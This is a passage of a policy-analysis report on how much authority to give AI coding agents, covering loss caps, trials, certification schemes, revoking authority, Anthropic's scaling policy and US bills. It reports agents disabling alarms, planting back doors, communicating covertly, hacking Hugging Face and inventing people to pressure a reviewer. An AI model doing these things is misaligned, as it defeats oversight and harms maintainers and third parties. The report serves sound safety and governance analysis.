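A trial with real merges can be expensive. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would fail about three times on average in a trial of the required length, costing about $600,000 without the cap and $6,000 with it. This is another reason for a person to hold the agent's changes for review during the trial.

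### Limits in place of evidence

The team could cap the loss by releasing each change to 1% of customers first, and to the rest only after a day without trouble. If the damage is proportional to the number of customers affected, a $200,000 loss becomes a $2,000 one, and this change to the release process replaces nearly 300,000 trials.

The cap needs evidence of its own, but much less. Suppose it fails to contain one bad merge in 100, perhaps because an alarm doesn't go off. The average loss is then

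0.99 × $2,000 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $3,980

and the team needs about 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. To show that the cap fails less than once in 100 times, the team would have to break a copy of the product on purpose about 300 times and see the cap hold every time. Engineers can automate most of that.

This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't cause the cap to fail. An agent that can silence the alarms or delete the backups could cause a bad merge and disable the cap at the same time, putting the full $200,000 at risk again. The agent therefore must not be able to tamper with the alarms, the backups or the release process.

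Zheng and colleagues allow for this kind of trade in their framework for ExxonMobil. As an organisation gets better at undoing mistakes, it can let a system act instead of only advise, and it can return the system to advising if conditions change. The organisation doesn't have to reassess what the model can do, because the model has not changed.

Limits cannot replace evidence for every kind of harm, though, because some harm is irreversible. If the agent sends customers' medical records to a stranger, no release process can undo the disclosure. The team can keep the records away from the agent, but if the job requires them, the team needs evidence that the agent will handle them properly.

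Copies of one model share its flaws, so they can also fail together. A limit on each agent therefore does not limit the total loss. Mollick (2026) recounts in *Agency and Agents* that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If 700 agents each had a $2,000 limit and all failed together, they could lose $1.4 million. The team should set one limit for all its agents combined.

Neither the limit nor the trial record protects against hidden harm. A back door causes no trouble during the day when only 1% of customers have the change, so the cap doesn't limit the harm and the trial counts the merge as clean. If the team takes 90 nights to discover the first back door, the agent will have merged another 1,800 changes by then. Understanding the model would be most valuable here, because granting less authority or running a longer trial does little to expose hidden faults.

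### One agent at five levels

The table below follows the coding agent from suggesting changes to acting unattended. It is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Besides the user's role, it includes the agent's environment and the size of the possible loss. It assumes a benefit of $2 per merge.

| Level | Evidence that could justify it | What would refute it | What no current evidence supports |
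|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests changes, which a maintainer applies | Reviewers find the faults that the team plants in suggestions | Reviewers accept planted faults | That reviewers would notice a skilfully hidden back door |
| 2. Edits and runs code in a closed workspace; a maintainer approves each merge | The same, and determined attempts to get out of the workspace fail | The agent reaches something outside, or tries to manipulate its reviewer | That no agent will find an exit the testers missed |
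| 3. Merges into the test copy at night | About 300 clean trials, if a bad merge costs $200; the team can restore the old copy | A failure rate above 1 in 100, or a failed restore | A good record on kinds of work outside the trial |
| 4. Merges into the live product under a $2,000 cap | About 3,000 clean trials that the agent cannot tell from real nights; a cap that has contained about 300 deliberate failures | Damage that gets past the cap, or worse behaviour once nobody holds the changes back | That the merged code contains no hidden faults |
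| 5. Merges anything, with no cap, and starts other agents | An explanation of the model that predicts its behaviour in new cases, from methods that reliably find hidden flaws | A serious prediction that fails | That any general-purpose model can safely have this authority |

At the first two levels, most of the evidence concerns the reviewers and the workspace. If reviewers find all 30 faults planted as a test, they may still miss up to about 10% of similar ones, so the team should repeat the test from time to time. The team needs to know little about the model as long as people actually read the changes.

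The agent's own record starts to matter at level 3. With a loss of $200, the team needs about 300 clean trials, or 15 nights. Those trials count for much less at level 4, because the test copy lacks real customers and their data. Shajari similarly argues that a trading agent that does well with simulated money has not shown how it will cope when its own orders move the price or the broker's system fails.

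The trials for Level 4 take 150 nights at 20 merges a night, and the provider may well replace the model before then. Instead of waiting, the team could lower the cap on what a bad merge can cost. With a cap of $400, about 600 trials are enough, and the team can finish them in a month.

No trial is long enough for level 5, because the loss has no cap and 3*L*/*B* therefore has no upper limit. The team would have to rely on understanding why the model behaves as it does, and nobody yet understands a general-purpose model well enough for that.

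### Certificates, envelopes and gates

Researchers have proposed several ways to formalise such judgements. Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates, which state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate. To get one, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an autonomy case, which is an argument, modelled on a safety case, that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. It runs its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer has to renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change, though the process can be quicker for a small update.

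They also sketch a test for finding an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the required score, a person or another AI starts approving its requests, then offering advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs to reach the score determines its level.

This test measures how much help an agent needs, not how much authority it will take. A capable agent that always stops for approval could pass the first round without help and be rated at the top level, even though its developer designed it for one level lower. A certificate would also show only that the agent asks for approval when it should, not that anyone reviews the request properly. Feng and colleagues have proposed the certificates and the test but have not tried either.

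Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, assess each action instead of certifying the agent. An action has to meet four conditions: it is what the user meant, it relies on admissible evidence, it follows a permitted method, and the agent has the authority to take it. The actions an agent may take alone form its delegation envelope:

{*a* : P(*a* meets all four conditions) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))}

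Here *R*(*a*) is the severity of action *a*, and α is the required probability, which never falls as severity rises. In their example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may book a domestic flight without asking if the flight is in the same cabin and costs at most $200 more, and if the agent uses the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. It has to ask a person about an international trip or a larger price difference.

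Armesto and Kolb leave the choice of α open, but the cost-benefit rule suggests one. If a wrong action costs *L* and the benefit is *B*, the probability of a wrong action has to be below *B*/*L*, so

α = 1 − *B*/*L*

With a $2 benefit, the required confidence is 99.9% for a $2,000 loss and 99.999% for a $200,000 loss. The formula does not reduce the evidence required. If a language model reports 99.999% confidence that an action is acceptable, the team would need hundreds of thousands of checked cases to know whether to believe it. The four conditions must also hold together. If each has an independent 99% probability of holding, all four hold only 96% of the time.

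Actions that are each permitted may still be forbidden in combination, as when one employee drafts a payment and then approves it. The software team might likewise forbid its agent from writing the tests used to decide whether its own change is good enough to merge.

The delegation envelope is a conceptual proposal, and Armesto and Kolb report no experiments with it, though they describe a sensible one. Researchers would change one condition, such as replacing the travel policy with an outdated copy, while leaving the request looking much the same, and check whether the agent notices. If a rule about acceptable documents helps the agent but longer thinking doesn't, poor reasoning didn't cause the failure.

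Two Intel engineers, Khan and Kumar K S (2026), set evidence conditions for five levels of coding agent in *Soei*. Their scheme is the closest to the software team's decision.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files, with human approval | A log of which edits really succeeded; a report of how often work comes back unchecked |
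| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | A check behind every claim of completion, or a clear flag; few unchecked results; no passwords in the logs |
| L3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A record of exactly which file version each agent used; checks behind at least 95% of claimed completions |
| L4 | Merge and deploy within a policy | Signed records of where each change came from; tests that confirm the tasks are done; automatic demotion if results get worse |

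Khan and Kumar K S tested the recording system, but the levels and targets are only proposals. The system analysed 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the agent's code-editing episodes ended with no check after the last edit (95% interval 17% to 36%). The agent also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, and 186 of them had no check between the edit and the claim of completion. So 42% of these claims followed a check, far below the 95% target for L3.

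These figures depend heavily on what counts as a check. An early version of the system put the uncorrected share of unchecked episodes at 42%, partly because it missed cases where the agent had tested its work in a browser. A later version put it at 25%. The system records only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so a failed test currently counts as proof. Khan and Kumar K S plan to fix this, and say an agent needs pass-or-fail results before it can move to L2.

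None of the conditions requires anyone to know why the model behaves as it does. They would help the team find out whether the agent finished its work, but a well-documented back door could meet all of them.

### A ceiling that performance cannot raise

A coding agent often produces the evidence used to judge it, because it runs the tests and its actions fill the logs. Zhang and Zhang therefore separate the authority an agent can earn from a ceiling that only a new human decision can raise. The team might start the agent at ten merges a night into the test copy and let a good record raise that to 50. Merging into the live product would still require a new human decision, however good the record was.

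Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected action can exceed the ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control sees every such action and correctly judges its effects. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, but a team using the scheme has to ensure that its monitor meets those conditions. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how well the scheme works in practice.

Below the ceiling, the agent's authority should still lapse when the evidence for it does. Shajari's scheme does this in four steps:

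1. The system considers only evidence that is both valid and applicable. An authentic, up-to-date test report is valid. It is applicable only if the present model and its surroundings meet the conditions the test assumed.
2. That evidence supports claims, such as "this agent trades safely in normal markets".
3. A policy turns the supported claims into authority, up to the ceiling.
4. Whenever the authority changes, its version number goes up. Each approval carries the number under which the system gave it, and a gateway rejects any action whose number is out of date.

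In Shajari's example, the system approves an order to buy shares under version 41, and the order joins a queue. Before it reaches the broker, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The gateway rejects the order, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit. Otherwise the order would go through on an approval that the evidence no longer supports. The software team needs a similar check if approved changes can wait for hours before they merge.

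### What the trading tests showed

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program and ran 48 tests covering six scenarios. In the market scenario, the agent could at first place real orders of up to $10,000, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the market moved outside the conditions of the agent's evaluation, the evaluation was still valid but no longer applied, and the agent lost its authority to place orders. It could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. When normal conditions returned, the system restored the agent's earlier authority.

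Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, because the evidence was about the old model. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly left the agent's authority unchanged. In a test of the version numbers, the gateway rejected an order approved under version 1 once version 2 was in force, and the order never reached the simulated broker.

The system also applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious one removed live trading and set a $1,000 limit, while the more tolerant one kept it and set a $5,000 limit. So to settle how much authority an agent should have, people have to agree on both the evidence and how much they are prepared to lose.

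The tests show that the program does what Shajari designed it to do, but they cover a single domain, and Shajari wrote the scheme, the program and the tests. A real broker might accept an order just after the gateway checks it but before the agent's authority shrinks, and the gateway could not recall the order. The scheme also doesn't yet deal with agents that behave differently when they are being evaluated. Shajari suggests also requiring the evidence to be representative of real use, but has not built this into the prototype.

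### When old evidence stops applying

A model update is the most obvious reason to reconsider a model's authority. If the team has no idea how the new version differs from the old one, it has to start counting trials from zero again. If it can justify 90% confidence that the new version practically never fails in the relevant way, the pessimistic calculation for prior knowledge gives about 750 trials instead of 3,000. The provider could support that confidence by explaining what it changed and correctly predicting the effects. Even partial understanding of a model could therefore save the team months of testing.

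An agent that rewrites its own instructions, notes or routines also needs new evidence. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent revises its routine for executing orders. The old evaluation still accurately describes the agent before the revision, but it can no longer justify letting the revised agent trade. If the new routine is better, another evaluation should show it.

New tools can expand what an agent does even if its task stays the same. In Zhang and Zhang's example, an agent uses a tool that runs tests on the agent's own machine, then replaces it with one that reports to a remote service. The agent now sends data over a network, which nobody considered when they approved the old tool. A tool's maker can also change what the tool does without renaming it, so checking the list of tools is not enough.

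Changes in the agent's surroundings are easier to overlook because they may happen in another department. If the company starts releasing the test copy to a few trusted customers, a level 3 agent is now changing a product people use. Someone might also turn off an alarm that was part of the reason for granting the authority. Zhang and Zhang would suspend the agent after any change that its grant did not allow for, even if its next action is small and well below the ceiling.

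The team should write these conditions into the grant. They could list the model version, the tools, the destination of the merged code and the alarms that must be working. A program could then check the conditions before each merge and stop the agent if one failed, so nobody would have to remember why that condition mattered.

### The incidents of 2026

A scheme like this can respond only to changes that a person or program detects. OpenAI assumed in its 2026 security tests that each agent was isolated from the others and from the internet. According to Mollick, this stopped being true in May, when agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared service. Staff erased the messages when they rebuilt the service after a separate security problem, without realising that agents had been using it to communicate. When the tests resumed in July, the agents found a way to communicate again,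 and many went on to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests only after other agents had broken into one of its own research systems and set off an alarm. The evidence that justified running these agents had stopped applying two months earlier, but OpenAI didn't know that. Version numbers would not have helped, because nobody had a reason to issue a new one.

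AISI's incident with Claude Mythos 5 is more relevant to human approval. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access. It submitted a bug fix containing malicious code to a real software project, then realised that a person would have to approve it. Mollick reports that it invented people to argue for the change and put pressure on the maintainer. Levels 1 and 2 depend on a maintainer's judgement, so the team should treat any attempt to manipulate a reviewer as grounds for withdrawing authority, even if the reviewer was not fooled.

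Regulators may also intervene. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. In early December the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission could open formal investigations that month over agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other companies.

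### Carrying out a withdrawal

A team can quickly withdraw an agent's permission to merge, but the agent may still have access afterwards. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in the raw logs of 16 of their 45 sessions. Anyone who can read such a log, including another agent, may be able to use any passwords or keys in it. The team should therefore change every password the agent has handled.

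The team also has to find the work the agent has already done and anything other people or agents have built on it. Looking at what happened shortly afterwards is not enough. Khan and Kumar K S traced 24 pairs of sessions in which one used files from the other, and the typical gap was nearly nine days. A search limited to sessions within ten minutes of each other found only six of the pairs. The team therefore needs to record which files each session reads and changes, starting before it grants the authority.

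A team can also withdraw authority too readily. Shajari warns that an attacker could feed the system false signs of trouble to make it keep reducing the agent's authority and cancelling its approved work. This does harm if it delays an urgent security fix. The team could stop the agent at once if there is clear evidence of tampering, but respond to an ambiguous warning by sending the agent's merges back to a maintainer until somebody has investigated. Shajari suggests that reducing authority may reasonably be faster than restoring it, with a waiting period to stop the agent from switching back and forth between levels.

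## What to do when the required understanding is missing

Nobody understands a general-purpose model as well as the highest level of authority would require. A team that wants to grant that level can wait, grant less authority, accept the risk openly, or change its rule. AI developers face the same choices with new models, and Anthropic's safety policy is the best-documented case because the company has rewritten it several times since 2023.

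### The choices

Waiting makes sense when it costs little and someone uses the time to study the model. If each unattended merge saves the software team $2 and the agent would make 20 a night, another year of human review costs about $14,600. That is worth paying to avoid more than a 7% chance of a $200,000 loss. But if nobody studies the model during that year, the team will face the same question afterward, probably about a newer model.

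Granting the model less authority is usually the better choice, because limiting the losses it can cause can make up for a great deal of missing evidence. This works badly if the harm is hidden or irreversible, or if the benefit comes only with full authority.

A team can also accept the risk openly, by writing down what it doesn't know, who could be hurt and why it is going ahead anyway. Other people can then object before anything goes wrong. Accepting the risk is reasonable when the people who accept it are the ones who would suffer from it. For example, a company may risk its own uptime, but it should not decide for its customers to risk losing their medical records.

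Changing a rule is justified when the rule was mistaken, as with the ACAS Xu property that 35 networks violated for an acceptable reason. Changing it looks much worse when the rule is about to block something profitable. One protection would be to delay any weaker rule and apply it only to models whose training has not begun. Anthropic's policy does not require a delay, since the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

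### The interpretability condition

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The company promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities, but it defined safeguards in detail only for the next level of capability. For the level after that, ASL-4, Anthropic guessed that it would need enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and evaluation to make an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 might require using interpretability "to demonstrate mechanistically" that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically, and described such methods as unsolved research problems.

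That came close to an understanding requirement, but Anthropic never made it binding. The company had said only what ASL-4 "may" require, and planned to write the rules later. Together with the promise to pause, however, that statement suggested that Anthropic would stop if interpretability did not advance fast enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

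The 2023 policy also said that competitors' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models at Anthropic. It allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how this exception grew. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic still introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

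Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic replaced its fixed lists of future safeguards with the "strong argument" that it now recommends to the industry. It kept interpretability in its own plan for models that can automate research. Anthropic would assess these models' alignment systematically, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and testing its auditing methods against adversaries. The July 2026 version keeps this wording.

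If the requirement is to demonstrate something mechanistically, researchers have to get a particular result, but they can meet a requirement to incorporate interpretability just by doing some interpretability work, and even a scan that nobody could interpret might count.

Anthropic also made this plan part of a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that it does not treat as hard commitments. It retired the goal on 19 October 2026, reporting that all recent system cards now include evidence from interpretability. It had also tested its alignment arguments on models with planted flaws, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It said it would spend more time considering which alignment goals work best.

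On the same day, Anthropic reported that it had met a different goal, to become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It had compared its automated system with the best human entries on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anyone with these results could tell whether Anthropic had met that goal. The interpretability goal came with no such comparison, so people can argue indefinitely about whether the company met it. Anthropic could have aimed to find, by examining the model's internals, a stated share of the planted flaws that its behavioural audits miss.

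### The dispute over the pause

Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause mainly because of competition. It argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace and leave Anthropic unable to do useful safety research.

This argument depends on how much stopping would raise the risk from competitors. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a competitor's has a 3% chance, independently. The total risk is about 4% if both companies go ahead and 3% if Anthropic stops. Stopping therefore makes the world safer unless it pushes the competitor's risk above about 4%, perhaps because the competitor no longer has to match Anthropic's safeguards or can no longer learn from its research. That could happen, but nobody has a good way to measure the effect, and a company that estimates it has a large financial interest in the answer.

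The second reason was rigidity. Anthropic had found that a specific list of controls for future models was "overly rigid".

A third reason, which Williams and Freund describe in their writing for the research organisation GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had reached a high threshold. Such a finding could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. The new risk reports don't automatically block anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers this an advantage because it makes candour easier.

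Any understanding requirement would give a company's staff an incentive to judge an explanation good enough, because they will know how a "no" would hurt their employer. Removing that consequence makes their report more honest but less useful for stopping a dangerous release. One could equally have somebody outside the company make the judgement.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, kept it but used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, since they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. They still see a loss, because a pause would have shown governments that a leading developer took the danger seriously enough to make a sacrifice. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company releases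 the model would probably get much less attention.

The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that a developer that only has to convince itself can always produce a safety case when the release matters enough. Anthropic and OpenAI would each judge the strength of their own argument. Thezvi also points out that Anthropic's remaining promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation, in which it has no clear lead over a competitor with worse safeguards. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the promises don't cover, but it would still make that decision itself.

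Once a company publishes its argument for releasing a model, outsiders can find flaws in it, as METR did when its questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the 2025 pilot. A bad argument can then embarrass the company, but the company can still release the model, because even a formal outside reviewer can only publish criticism. Williams and Freund, who are friendlier to the new policy, also worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They suggest some promises Anthropic could easily have made anyway, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for any model above a certain capability.

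### If nobody can meet the requirement

A strict understanding requirement might amount to a ban, because researchers may never be able to explain a large model well enough to meet it. A ban can be acceptable if it applies to only one level of authority. For example, EASA's draft guidance excludes artificial general intelligence, but this doesn't stop anyone from using AI for less critical work.

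The 2023 policy was harder to enforce because it required the company to pause development of stronger models if the evidence was missing. A smaller consequence would be easier to enforce. For example, a developer that could not make the mechanistic argument might keep its model from training successors unsupervised but still sell it to programmers. Competition would make even that promise hard to keep, since automated AI research may be where a developer gains most from giving its models more authority. But the company would lose less by admitting that it had fallen short than if it had to pause development.

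The worry about careless rivals also matters mainly for the few companies at the frontier. If the software team keeps reviewing changes by hand, a competitor may ship features sooner, but the competitor's agent doesn't become more dangerous. For the frontier companies, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds all of them. Anthropic says as much in its policy, where it calls governance by third parties probably the best way to apply its recommendations. A national law wouldn't bind foreign developers, so competition would remain a reason to seek agreement between countries.

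### Bad proof and spoiled measures

If the requirement is vague, developers will be tempted to satisfy it with whatever evidence they already have. A regulator can avoid this by specifying the result developers must achieve, without prescribing a method, which Hubinger warned against. It could require a developer to predict how its model will respond to changes that the regulator chooses, or to find most of the realistic flaws that an outside team has planted. The outside team matters because a developer that plants its own flaws can choose ones it knows how to find.

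Even a good measure can stop working once developers optimise against it. Grosse's sketch rules out training against the features it monitors, but developers can also spoil a measure by using it to choose between models.

Suppose a developer tries 20 training recipes and only one removes the flaw. The scan passes 95% of sound models and 20% of flawed ones. On average, about one sound model and four flawed ones will pass, so a model that passes is still flawed about four times in five. This happens even though the developer never trained a model against the scan, because most of the recipes failed and the developer kept the models that passed.

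The usual answer in machine learning is to hold back a test. An outside evaluator could keep a second scan, or a set of planted flaws, hidden from the developer and use it only for the final decision. The developer learns something about the hidden test each time the evaluator rejects a model, so the evaluator has to replace the test occasionally. The developer should also report how many versions it tried.

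### Letting AI do the understanding

People may also stop doing the analysis themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had too much evidence to read and had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". In the same week, Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and needed new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a time when AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment and are also good at manipulating evidence.

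Turner's proposal allowed AI help only from systems that the developers could predict to the same standard. That would solve the problem, but no useful assistant could currently meet that standard. A weaker rule would have people check a random sample of the assistant's work. If AI agents mark 10,000 transcripts as harmless, and people reread a random 300 of them and find no mistakes, the agents have probably missed no more than about 100. This may be good enough for estimating how often a model cuts corners, but 100 missed transcripts could easily include the one that shows sabotage.

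Sampling also requires that people can recognise mistakes. They can often do this when reading a transcript, but they often can't judge a claim about what a pattern of activations means. They can still test such a claim by deriving a prediction from the assistant's explanation and running the experiment. Whether an explanation passes tests that its author did not choose matters more than who wrote it. The assistant should also not be a copy or close relative of the model under investigation, because it might share the flaw or help conceal it.

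### Who would judge under the US bills

If developers should not judge their own arguments, someone else has to. In September 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

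Anthropic has also circulated its own draft AI safety bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of it.

| Proposal | Who would test models | When the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | If the Commerce Secretary considers it unacceptably dangerous |
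| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered independent evaluators, whom developers may pay | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from certain causes |

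When nobody understands the model, the party with the burden of proof, shown in the last column, loses. A licence like the one in the MONITOR Act can leave the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would need grounds for expecting an imminent disaster, so ignorance about a model would favour its release. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the company's proposals sensible policies that Congress should adopt.

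The bills also differ on whether the testers should be officials. Supporters of private verifiers think a market can keep up with the technology better than a fixed set of rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom called for competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. However, a verifier paid by developers has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft forbids tying payment to the results, but a developer could still hire a different verifier the next year. A regulator could avoid this by assigning verifiers and paying them from a levy on the industry.

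The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent. It adds that a gate run by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would be only as strong as the centre's ability to keep up with new releases. Thezvi warns that a government could use a veto over releases as leverage for unrelated demands. Published standards, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but would slow the process.

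Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problem of access. OpenAI has announced such a scheme with four outside organisations, and Anthropic has committed to one. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support these evaluators, including who should fund them, what they should see and how to protect their independence. Evaluators inside a company could check whether training had made a measure unreliable, or count how many versions failed before one passed. Under the voluntary schemes, they need the company's continuing permission. The SAFE AI Act would make the evaluators government staff, have them test models before internal use as well as before release, and let the Commerce Secretary act on what they find.

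It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. In the meantime, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

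As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills would require a developer to explain why its model behaves as it does. A regulator could perhaps add that requirement to the safety standards under the SAFE AI Act. The act's liability rules might affect the software team sooner, since they would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A provider that could be sued over its agent's back door would have a much stronger reason to find out whether the agent was inclined to write one, and to tell its customers what it found.
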